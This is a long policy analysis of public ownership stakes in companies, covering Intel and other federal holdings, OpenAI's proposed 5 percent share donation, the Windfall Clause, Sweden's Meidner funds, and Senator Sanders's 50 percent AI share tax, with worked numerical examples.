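Budget rules record a purchase of shares as spending, much like a grant, and make very little provision for returns. Roytburg points out that the rise in Intel's value therefore appears in no budget document. Henagan argues that this accounting leads agencies to make worse decisions, and proposes a new method for equity stakes.

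Even with a law in place, the payments would be small. Selling the full stake at $59.70 a share would raise a one-time sum of about $76 per resident. A fund that instead paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give each resident about $3.80 annually, and it would have to sell shares to do so.

### The other federal stakes

Intel was the start of a much larger portfolio, and the table lists the main deals. The terms for Lithium Americas and Westinghouse come from the Washington Examiner's *List*, and those for USA Rare Earth and the quantum companies come from Finviz, an investor site. The 15 percent figure for MP Materials comes from *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder*, a blog post by moeonmargin (2026).

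| Company and date | Size of the stake | Instrument | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, July 2025 | About 15 percent; $400 million | Convertible preferred shares and a warrant | Rare-earth magnets made without China |
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9 percent; $8.9 billion of grants | Ordinary shares and warrants | American chip manufacturing |
| Lithium Americas, 2025 | 5 percent, plus 5 percent of its joint venture with General Motors | Warrants | Domestic lithium |
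| Trilogy Metals, October 2025 | 10 percent; $35.6 million | Shares and warrants | Copper and other minerals in Alaska |
| Westinghouse, October 2025 | 20 percent of profits beyond $17.5 billion | "Participation interest" | New nuclear reactors |
| USA Rare Earth, January 2026 | 10 percent | Equity stake | Less dependence on Chinese rare earths |
| Nine quantum computing companies, May 2026 | $2 billion in all, half of it for IBM | Letters for grants that include equity | Leadership in quantum computing |
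| GlobalFoundries and six smaller companies, July 2026 | Still under negotiation | Letters of intent | The AI supply chain |
| Whole portfolio | 40 companies by October 2026; $26.5 billion across 29 deals by mid-2026 | Mixed | |

The count of 40 companies comes from DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, and the dollar total comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, a public tracker of the deals. The two counts follow different rules. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once and leaves out the DFC's investments because Congress expressly authorised them. It includes pending deals, unused warrants and the golden share in US Steel, which carries no ordinary financial claim. The tracker counts deals rather than companies and includes the DFC's investments. The 40 companies therefore include some in which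 the government has no shares it could sell now.

Several of the newest entries are especially tentative. In July, Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* reported that GlobalFoundries and the six others had signed letters of intent but still had to negotiate final terms. Roytburg describes the quantum agreements as closer to outlines of terms than completed purchases.

The administration chose these companies for their importance to national security and supply chains. Critical minerals companies accounted for nine of the first sixteen deals on the tracker, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*, after China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025. The federal portfolio is concentrated in mining and chips, with about a third of the money in Intel, and it favours companies that private investors had been reluctant to finance.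 A fund meant to pay citizens would instead spread its money widely and look for good returns. The portfolio may still serve its own purpose well, since an American source of magnets could be worth having even if the Treasury never profited from MP Materials.

The stakes also differ from those of 2008, when the government bought into failing banks and car makers. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, objects that the new deals are bids for control with no plan for selling the shares. The 2008 programme had a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. Roytburg found that nothing similar covers the current holdings. The agencies publish no combined list, so a citizen would have to consult a think tank to find out what the public owns. Companies not listed on a stock exchange, such as the chip-technology firm xLight,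 file no public accounts with the regulator.

### A cut of Nvidia's sales

The administration has also asked for money from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The administration later said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more advanced chip, there if the government received 25 percent, according to WTOP's *Donald Trump Stocks* (2026).

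A revenue share of this kind is a fee on sales and gives the public no ownership. A shareholder has a claim only on what is left after costs, while the government collects the same fee whatever the chips cost. If Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips to China that cost $6 billion to make and deliver, the government collects $2.5 billion, and Nvidia's profit on the sales falls from $4 billion to $1.5 billion. If the chips had cost $9 billion, the government would still collect $2.5 billion, and Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion.

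The fee brings in cash immediately, which the Intel stake has not done. But it stops when the sales stop, and the government cannot sell it or benefit from Nvidia's growth elsewhere. It also gives officials a financial reason to approve exports they had restricted on security grounds. Its legal basis is doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Trump has since talked about taking an actual stake in Nvidia. Primack reported on 2 December that senior White House officials wanted those comments taken seriously. Nvidia had no unpaid grants to convert, but Primack writes that Trump has "a different sort of leverage" over its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Members of Congress were questioning Huang at the time about chip smuggling to China.

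### The sovereign wealth fund that was ordered

In February 2025, six months before the Intel deal, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a US sovereign wealth fund within 90 days. The deadline passed in May 2025 and no fund followed. After the Intel announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC that the stake was "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

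The stakes have not gone into one. In July 2026 they were still scattered across Commerce, Defense, Energy and the DFC, each with its own rules. In October DeHaven described a formal federal body for holding equity as a Democratic proposal. The administration thus began collecting shares without first deciding who should manage them, when to sell, or what to do with the money.

### Which AI companies need public money

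The Intel deal depended on the company's need for funds that the government controlled. Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, can get capital without giving the government shares. Anthropic's share offering in November raised about nine times what Intel received, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised nearly as much as Anthropic in June. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's advertising profits.

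OpenAI, which cut its fundraising target this autumn, is the most likely exception. A July podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, discussed a possible federal holding. International Business Times reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, flat over two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. But private investors were still willing to put in billions.

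Grants on the scale of Intel's would also buy very little of these companies. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, $8.9 billion would buy 0.7 percent of the company, and a 9.9 percent stake would cost about $124 billion. All the money the government had put into its portfolio by mid-2026 would buy only 2.1 percent.

The government could offer other things that AI developers want in exchange for shares, such as federal land, power connections, contracts or permission to export. This would cost the Treasury little cash, but it would give companies a reason to see public decisions as something they can buy, and the government a reason to withhold approval until a company offers it a stake.

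Public money would matter more if private finance became scarce. Suppose OpenAI's valuation fell to $500 billion and it needed a $20 billion federal loan to keep building data centres. The government could ask for warrants to buy 2 percent of the company at that valuation. If OpenAI repaid the loan and recovered to $1.25 trillion, the warrants would be worth about $15 billion, or $44 per resident. If the company failed, the warrants would be worthless and the public could also lose the $20 billion.

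## Shares donated by the companies: OpenAI's 5 percent proposal and what it would buy

A company that doesn't need public money can still offer the government shares. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed giving the United States 5 percent of the company, and he wanted every other leading American developer to give the same share. Under an earlier plan for voluntary giving, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits long before they had any.

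### A promise made before the profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative advances in AI. The group worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, though the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, already gave an OpenAI email address.

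The amount due would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profits within its band. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profits in this band in the example | Amount due |
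|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company would give away almost a tenth of its profits. In 2019, however, that payment was distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company had a 1 percent chance of ever earning so much, and that it would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at about 10 percent a year, they put the present cost at $64.9 billion if the profits came, and the expected cost at 1 percent of that, or $649 million. (Discounting at exactly 10 percent gives roughly $100 billion and $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.) Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414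 million that year, again in 2010 dollars.

The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts defer to their judgement about gifts and assess a decision by what the directors could foresee. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. Zuckerberg made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay if the directors had foreseen it, but the grant was reasonable when they made it.

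Giving away shares had become more expensive for OpenAI by 2026, when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Donating 5 percent would immediately cost its owners tens of billions, however the company later performed. But the donated shares would also have had value immediately, whereas the Windfall Clause would have collected nothing from OpenAI in 2026 because the company was losing money.

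O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, but they thought a promise from companies was easier to obtain because it required the consent of individual companies instead of a political majority. They also thought the money could go to people in any country, whereas OpenAI later proposed a national fund.

### The Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, in a policy paper that Gardels quotes at length. The fund would give all citizens, even those who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The paper's only statement about where the money would come from is that policymakers and AI companies "should work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". The fund could hold a varied portfolio of long-term investments, both in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. It could also pay what it earns straight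 to citizens, however much or little wealth they already have.

This wording doesn't specify the fund's size or whether a gift of shares, a tax or a purchase with public money would "seed" it. It also leaves open who would appoint the managers, who would vote the shares and whether the fund could sell them. Payments to citizens are described only as something the fund "could" make. OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces the paper. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

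The April paper's passage on the fund doesn't mention donations, although The Next Web (2026) described the paper as a plan to pool donated shares. Gardels notes that Altman had elsewhere suggested an annual tax that companies would pay in shares. The idea of donating shares comes from Altman's private talks with the administration.

### The talks with the Trump administration

Those talks began more than a year before the paper. Altman pitched a government stake directly to President Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials several times, according to *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the article with which the Washington news outlet NOTUS broke the story on 4 June 2026. Its three unnamed sources said the discussions centred on companies voluntarily giving up shares, and one said the returns might fund a dividend to every household.

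Trump confirmed the idea the next day. He told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies, and added, "I have spoken to all of them" (Fortune, 2026). However, a source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

Officials had not agreed where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, Semafor reported in mid-June. Altman had first imagined a mixture of Trump Accounts and Alaska's oil fund. Lutnick's preference was awkward because the administration had dropped its plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in 2025 over worries about the national debt. Trump said he would soon gather "the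 top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public. That meeting had not taken place when Semafor published its report, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the idea.

The Financial Times reported the 5 percent figure on 2 July, citing two people familiar with the talks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put the stake's value at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent, and had spoken with Senator Sanders. He hoped to include other developers, among them Google, Meta and Anthropic, but none had indicated that it would take part. A source said the same day that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking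 a stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quoted another source who described OpenAI's own conversations as "very preliminary".

Little has come of the plan since. In late October, Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some large public pension plans would profit from the AI boom long before any of the proposals for a public stake were carried out. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced agreed terms or a share transfer, and White House officials were instead promoting a stake in Nvidia. OpenAI's valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion, which would make 5 percent worth $62.5 billion, enough to pay each US resident about $9 a year under a 5 percent payout rule.

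### Who could accept the shares

Federal agencies generally can't keep a private gift unless Congress has passed a law that allows them to, as the legal site Just Security explains. Some of these laws restrict a gift's purpose or forbid donors from attaching conditions, which would matter to a company that wanted its shares to pay for a citizen dividend. An agency that can keep a gift still needs an appropriation or other legal authority to spend the money.

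The Treasury can accept shares under a long-standing statute, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt, so the public stake would disappear at once. Shortly before Trump Accounts launched on 4 July, it opened another route. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) offered to take large gifts of "readily tradable public company stock" and pass them on to eligible children. OpenAI's shares don't qualify because the company is not yet listed. Anthropic or SpaceX could now use this route if the Treasury approved their stock, but the shares would go into children's accounts rather than a public fund.

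A national fund that held the shares and paid adults would almost certainly need a new law. Axios said an act of Congress would likely be necessary, and noted that the Intel deal had relied on the CHIPS Act, which has no equivalent for AI developers. When Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that creating one would probably require congressional approval.

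Some Republican senators were unenthusiastic. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the stake proposal a "head-scratcher", and John Kennedy of Louisiana said he trusted AI company leaders "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom". OpenAI could avoid Congress by giving the shares to a private charity with instructions to pay citizens, but voters would have no control over the charity, and the government would not become a partner in the way Trump described.

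### Who would pay for the gift

If OpenAI created new shares for the public, each existing owner's holding would lose a twentieth of its value through dilution. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26 percent in late 2025, would contribute roughly a quarter of the gift, or some $15 billion at the latest valuation. That part of the donation would move money from a charity to the government. According to The Next Web, the talks had not settled how the donation would affect the foundation's stake and control.

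Individual owners could give away shares they already hold without diluting anyone else's stake. In June, Brad Gerstner, a large investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was encouraging founders as well as companies to donate shares, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog relaying the Financial Times' reporting.

Equal percentages would also produce very unequal gifts. At a valuation of $4 trillion, 5 percent of Alphabet is worth $200 billion, more than three times OpenAI's contribution, although much of Alphabet's value comes from advertising. Anthropic would give $75 billion at its offer price. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a promise that left its signatories able to compete with companies that refused to sign, and including every leading lab, as Altman insists, would meet that aim. This protection matters less for shares than for cash, because a company that gives away shares can still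 spend as much on chips and researchers, though it has to accept a lower price per share the next time it raises money.

For OpenAI's owners to break even, the remaining 95 percent would have to be worth as much as the whole company was before the gift. That means the gift would have to raise OpenAI's value by a nineteenth, or about $66 billion at the latest valuation. Critics have suggested several ways it could do so.

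### What the donors might get in return

The timing in July made the offer look like an attempt to placate the government. Six days before the Financial Times report, OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According to Tom's Hardware, Lutnick had warned Altman not to release it without approval. Axios wrote that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

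The delay can't have been the original motive, because Altman had first suggested a stake more than a year earlier and NOTUS had reported the talks three weeks before the delay. The talks also hadn't won OpenAI an easy approval. Anthropic, which was reportedly not discussing a stake, fared worse. US export controls kept two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline everywhere for most of June. But Anthropic had also resisted the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its treatment may have had other causes. It regained access at the start of July, just before the report that it had never discussed a stake.

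Any goodwill might also be short-lived, because the shares would pass to the next administration, which would have no reason to feel grateful to OpenAI. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI czar, cautioned against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

A more lasting benefit would be lighter regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership ties the public interest to the companies' profits and valuations. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might hesitate to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment. The sums are modest for the Treasury. If a new rule cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about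 $6 billion, less than a thousandth of what the federal government spends in a year. Political pressure against such a rule could be greater if millions of voters received payments from the fund. Every kind of public stake creates this conflict between regulating a company and profiting from it.

The stake would not bind other regulators either. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI when the talks became public, and a federal fund would give their states no direct reason to stop. Altman has said that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". The same week, he proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI. Axios suggested that such a forum might allow the government to invest while regulating more lightly.

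Public hostility is a problem for the companies, particularly when they want to build data centres. NOTUS cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and it describes local resistance to construction as a threat to the industry. Trump said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better". But local authorities make many of the decisions about data centres, and a federal stake wouldn't oblige them to approve one. A resident who expects a higher electricity bill is unlikely to drop their opposition for $9 a year. None of the reports on the talks describes a permit, or a promise of one, in exchange for shares.

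Several critics suspect that OpenAI is seeking an implied promise of rescue. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* recounts that in late 2025 the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of government support, then quickly withdrew the remark. Altman said at the time that the government should not bail out AI companies and that the market would deal with OpenAI if it failed. But the company was asking the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees, though the stated purpose was to expand industrial capacity.

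The developers' losses make the suspicion plausible. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Fortune (2026) argued that a stake in companies losing so much is closer to a bailout than to a sovereign wealth fund. That description would fit if the government bought new shares from OpenAI, because the company would receive cash. OpenAI would receive no cash for donated shares, so any bailout would have to come later.

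Owning 5 percent would give the government only a weak financial reason to rescue an AI company. If it spent $20 billion on a rescue that restored $100 billion of value to shareholders, its shares would gain $5 billion, and private owners would get the other $95 billion. Protecting jobs, national security and the health of the banks would be much stronger reasons, and they would exist without a stake. In 2008 the government rescued banks and car makers in which it had owned no shares.

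Lenders might still see a rescue as more likely and charge OpenAI less interest. If the company had $100 billion of debt and its interest rate fell by half a percentage point, it would save $500 million a year. At the 10 percent discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used, that saving would be worth $5 billion even if it lasted forever, far short of the $66 billion that would repay the owners.

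The offer also came as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the general public. The Decoder suggested that close ties with the government just before the share sale would also give the company political protection against future regulation. Some investors told Axios that the idea looked like a public relations stunt. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Intel's share price rose steeply after the government took its stake, but chip stocks in general were rising at the time.

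Events since July suggest that the prospect of a stake did little for OpenAI's fundraising. The company cut its target for private funding in the autumn and postponed its public offering to 2027. This isn't a fair test of a completed gift, because investors never knew whether there would be one. Anthropic, which reportedly stayed out of the talks, completed its own offering in the meantime, which shows that a developer can sell tens of billions of dollars of stock without first giving the government a stake.

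### A small gift against a large tax

Avoiding a heavier tax is the only benefit that could plausibly be worth $66 billion. Sanders's bill would take 50 percent of the largest AI companies' shares, ten times what Altman suggested. If OpenAI's owners saw a 20 percent chance that such a law would pass, their expected loss would be 10 percent of the company. A gift of 5 percent would pay for itself if it roughly halved that chance.

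The chance was probably never that high, and a gift probably would not halve it. Semafor described Congress as largely sceptical of a one-time tax. Sanders discussed a fund with Altman and still filed his bill at 50 percent. On the right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also wanted half of the companies' equity and told NOTUS that the public should not accept "tip money". By offering 5 percent, OpenAI may even have helped those who want more, because it conceded that the public deserves a share and left only the percentage to argue about.

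Donating shares could not give OpenAI permanent protection, because a later Congress could keep the shares and tax the company as well. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested that a Windfall Clause might release companies from their promise if donations and taxes together exceeded a reasonable limit. Such a release would not help a company that had already handed over its shares, because it would have nothing left to withhold.

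Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Several small benefits could together be worth more to OpenAI's owners than any one of them appears to be. But on the known evidence, $62.5 billion looks like a high price for favours that the government has not promised and could withdraw.

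### OpenAI's case for a stake

According to The Next Web, Altman says that giving the public a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way to share the gains from AI. A donated stake would reach people who have no savings to invest, which was a goal of the April paper, and it would cost the Treasury nothing. Altman has supported the idea since early 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6 and the filing for a public offering, which counts against the view that he invented it to solve that summer's problems.

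It is harder to defend the claim that this would be the *best* way. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the July report with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Unlike a tax, a voluntary fund receives shares only from the companies that choose to give them. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects AI developers to pay no normal dividends "for a very long time", so the public would have to sell its shares to get money from them. Vice President JD Vance said, though, that Trump preferred shares to cash payouts.

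An AI lobbyist told Semafor that no company would make a real effort to carry out the idea, including those that had spoken favorably of it. OpenAI could answer that doubt now by signing a binding promise to transfer 5 percent of its shares as soon as the law provides a fund to receive them, whatever its rivals decide.

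## Shares collected as a tax: the Sanders bill and its forerunners

A tax paid in shares applies to every company that meets its conditions, including companies that would never give up shares voluntarily. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of each company at once, while two earlier plans would have taken shares gradually. Sweden adopted a weakened version of one of those earlier plans.

### Worker funds in Sweden

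LO, Sweden's main trade union confederation, negotiated similar pay for similar work across the country. As a result, the most profitable companies paid less than they could afford, and their owners kept the difference. LO's economist Rudolf Meidner wanted to correct this, and in 1976 its congress adopted his plan. Each year, larger companies would give union-controlled funds new shares worth 20 percent of their profits.

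The company would keep its profits and could go on investing them, while its ownership slowly changed. If its annual profits equaled 10 percent of its value, the new shares would add 2 percent to the share count each year, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. If it earned 20 percent, that would take about 18 years.

Employers called this expropriation, and many leading Social Democrats disliked it too. The Social Democratic government passed a much weaker law in December 1983, about eleven weeks after tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm. Instead of having to issue new shares, companies paid a 20 percent tax on profits above an exempt amount and a small payroll charge, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company. By 1991 the funds owned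 7 percent of Swedish company stock, according to Bruenig.

The centre-right parties had promised to abolish the funds and did so after winning the 1991 election. Few people fought to keep them. The funds paid a return into the national pension system rather than to individual workers, so no household lost a payment when they closed. The new government used much of the money to set up research foundations.

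### Altman's annual tax

OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman proposed a share tax in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, five years before the talks about a 5 percent gift. Each year, American companies above a certain valuation would transfer shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value to an "American Equity Fund", and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of private land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares. Altman estimated that the distribution would reach about $13,500 per adult within a decade, assuming that companies and land roughly doubled in value.

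An annual tax compounds. If a company pays in new shares, its earlier owners keep 97.5 percent of their stake each year, so they lose 22 percent of the company in ten years and half in 28. Two years of the tax would have collected 4.9 percent of OpenAI, about as much as the one-time gift Altman discussed in 2026. But citizens would have received some of the shares directly, so the fund would not necessarily have built up a controlling block.

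Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose academic article is the basis for the Sanders bill, chose a one-time tax because even a low annual rate could eventually give the government control. They left the rate to politicians but wrote that they did not envision a controlling stake. Sanders set the rate at 50 percent.

### How the Sanders tax would work

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company to issue enough new shares to the Treasury that the Treasury holds 50 percent of all the company's shares immediately after the tax is paid. A company with 4 billion shares would therefore issue another 4 billion. If it was worth $800 billion, each share would fall from $200 to $100, because the same value would be split among twice as many shares. The existing owners would lose $400 billion.

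The company would have to issue the new shares in the same classes as the old ones. A founder who controlled 51 percent of the votes through special shares would drop to 25.5 percent, because the fund would receive an equal number of those shares. The bill would override any limit in the company's charter, so shareholders could not block the new shares by refusing to authorise them. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares.

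A second rule would keep the fund's half from shrinking. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. This would cover shares paid to employees, including those promised before the law passed.

Suppose the same company, now with 8 billion shares at $100 each, raises $40 billion from investors. Afterwards it is worth $840 billion. If p is the new share price, the investors receive 40/p billion shares and the fund receives the same number, so

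p × (8 + 80/p) = 840, which gives p = 95.

| | Before the sale | After, without matching | After, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to new investors | None | 400 million | 421 million |
| Shares given to the fund | None | None | 421 million |
| Share price | $100 | $100 | $95 |
| Value of the fund's shares | $400 billion | $400 billion | $420 billion |
| Value of earlier private owners' shares | $400 billion | $400 billion | $380 billion |
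| Value of new investors' shares | None | $40 billion | $40 billion |

The share price falls by 5 percent, and $20 billion passes from the earlier private owners to the fund. The new investors lose nothing because they know about the rule and pay only $95 a share. In effect, the matching rule takes half of the money a company raises by selling shares. Anthropic raised roughly $79 billion for itself in November. If the fund had already owned half the company, the offering would have cost the other owners about $39.5 billion.

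This could stop a company from making good investments. If it raises the $40 billion by selling shares and spends it on data centres, they have to be worth $80 billion before the earlier private owners break even. If it borrows the money, those owners break even at $40 billion, because the bill matches only stock and partnership interests, not ordinary loans. Companies would therefore rely on retained profits or borrow more, which would make them more fragile in a downturn. The rule would hurt companies that finance themselves far less than companies like OpenAI, which lose money and depend on investors.

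Paying staff in shares would also become expensive for the other private owners. If the company gives employees $10 billion of shares, the fund's holding keeps its value and those owners bear the full $10 billion. If it pays the $10 billion in cash, the fund bears half the cost. Large companies could switch to cash, but young ones often pay in shares because they have little cash.

Some protection against dilution makes sense, because a company could otherwise issue cheap shares to friendly investors. But a sale at full price reduces the fund's share of the votes, not the value of its stake. Without matching, the fund in the example would still have had $400 billion and 47.6 percent of the votes. A narrower rule could match only shares issued below market price.

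### Which companies would owe it

Sanders says the bill targets the largest AI companies, but the text of his U.S. Senate bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses. Companies under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the tax by splitting into small subsidiaries.

| Type of business | What the definition includes |
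|---|---|
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 calculations |
| AI data centers | Sites that train or run AI models at scale, or sites above 20 megawatts with very high power per rack or liquid cooling |
| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or large-scale AI |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence from people |

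The first row describes the frontier AI companies. The other three extend the tax to Nvidia, to memory makers and to landlords who build data centres for other companies. A manufacturer of self-steering tractors might owe half its robotics business. The American Action Forum objects to this "expansive scope". Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested a slightly more selective test, under which a supplier such as a chip maker would owe the tax if it earned more than a certain percentage of its revenue from companies already classified as AI firms.

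The threshold also creates a cliff. A robotics company with $199 million of sales owes nothing, but one with $201 million loses half its shares. If the company is worth $2 billion, one more large sale could cost its owners $1 billion. They might turn customers away or sell the company before it reached the threshold. Taxing a rising percentage of the shares, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered, would soften the effect.

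A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would take half of only the AI business. The AI company could not finance, own shares in, share directors with, or enter a joint venture with any other kind of business. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and took two years to do it, though a local telephone network is easier to identify than Google's AI business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares the task to separating companies' online and offline businesses in 1998, when the two were about to merge.

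Google's search engine, for instance, answers many questions with text from its Gemini models. After a separation, the search company would have to buy that text from the AI company, and the price in the contract would determine which company made the profit. Alphabet's shareholders would own all of the search company but only half of the AI company, so they would gain $5 for every $10 of profit that the contract shifted to search. Alphabet could sign such a contract before the companies had separate directors.

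The bill would also force out some existing investors, because the AI company could not be "held by any entity" engaged in another business. Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to give up theirs in Anthropic. Since the bill doesn't define "held", a strict reading might also stop a bank or an insurer from owning the shares. Google DeepMind would have to leave Alphabet, whose advertising profits now pay for its research. DeepMind would then have to borrow or sell shares under the matching rule.

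### Investment and relocation

Each company would pay the initial tax only once, but any company that crossed the threshold later would owe it too, so the tax would also discourage new investment. Someone who invests $1 billion in a start-up and expects to lose half the stake to the fund needs that stake to grow to $2 billion just to break even.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investors would put less money into AI and that public influence over companies could also delay some kinds of development. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the harms AI is already causing. They also expect AI to remain profitable enough to attract capital, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. Their optimism is less convincing for a 50 percent stake, with matching, than for the smaller stake they had in mind.

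Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square, a news service, predicted that the bill would drive companies abroad. Its anti-inversion rules address the simplest way to leave. In an inversion, an American company arranges for a foreign company to buy it and becomes foreign on paper, while its owners and offices stay much the same. Under the bill, the new parent would still count as American if the old shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers mainly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. Companies with substantial business in the new home country would be exempt.

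These rules apply to existing companies. They would not stop researchers from leaving OpenAI to found a company in London or Toronto, or investors from backing it. Founding a company abroad would be slower and riskier than changing an existing company's address, because the new company would need chips, electricity and customers, many of which are in the United States. Still, the larger danger for American AI is probably that the next generation of companies would start elsewhere.

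The bill penalizes underpayment more heavily than failure to file. If a company pays too little, the bill recalculates the tax at 60 percent instead of 50, which would mean 150 new shares for every 100 old ones. A company that fails to file a return would owe the shares plus only $1 million. To help the government find companies that hide their AI sales, businesses would report AI purchases above $25 million to the tax authority, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

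### Where the $7 trillion comes from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in a June press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. At that size, the bill's 5 percent annual payout would be just over $1,000 per person. The release does not list the companies. If the fund owns half of each one, they must be worth $14 trillion in total, far more than the leading developers alone are worth.

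| Companies included | Combined value | Fund's half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at mid-2026 valuations | $1.8 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| These two plus all of SpaceX ($1.96 trillion) and Alphabet ($4 trillion) | $7.8 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| These four plus all of Nvidia, at the $5 trillion it reached in October 2025 | $12.8 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $7 trillion |

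The figures in the second and third rows are too high, because the fund would get no share of SpaceX's rocket business, Alphabet's advertising or Nvidia's video game chips. To reach $7 trillion, the fund would also need large parts of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom. Narrowing the bill to frontier developers would address many of the complaints about its scope but remove most of the money.

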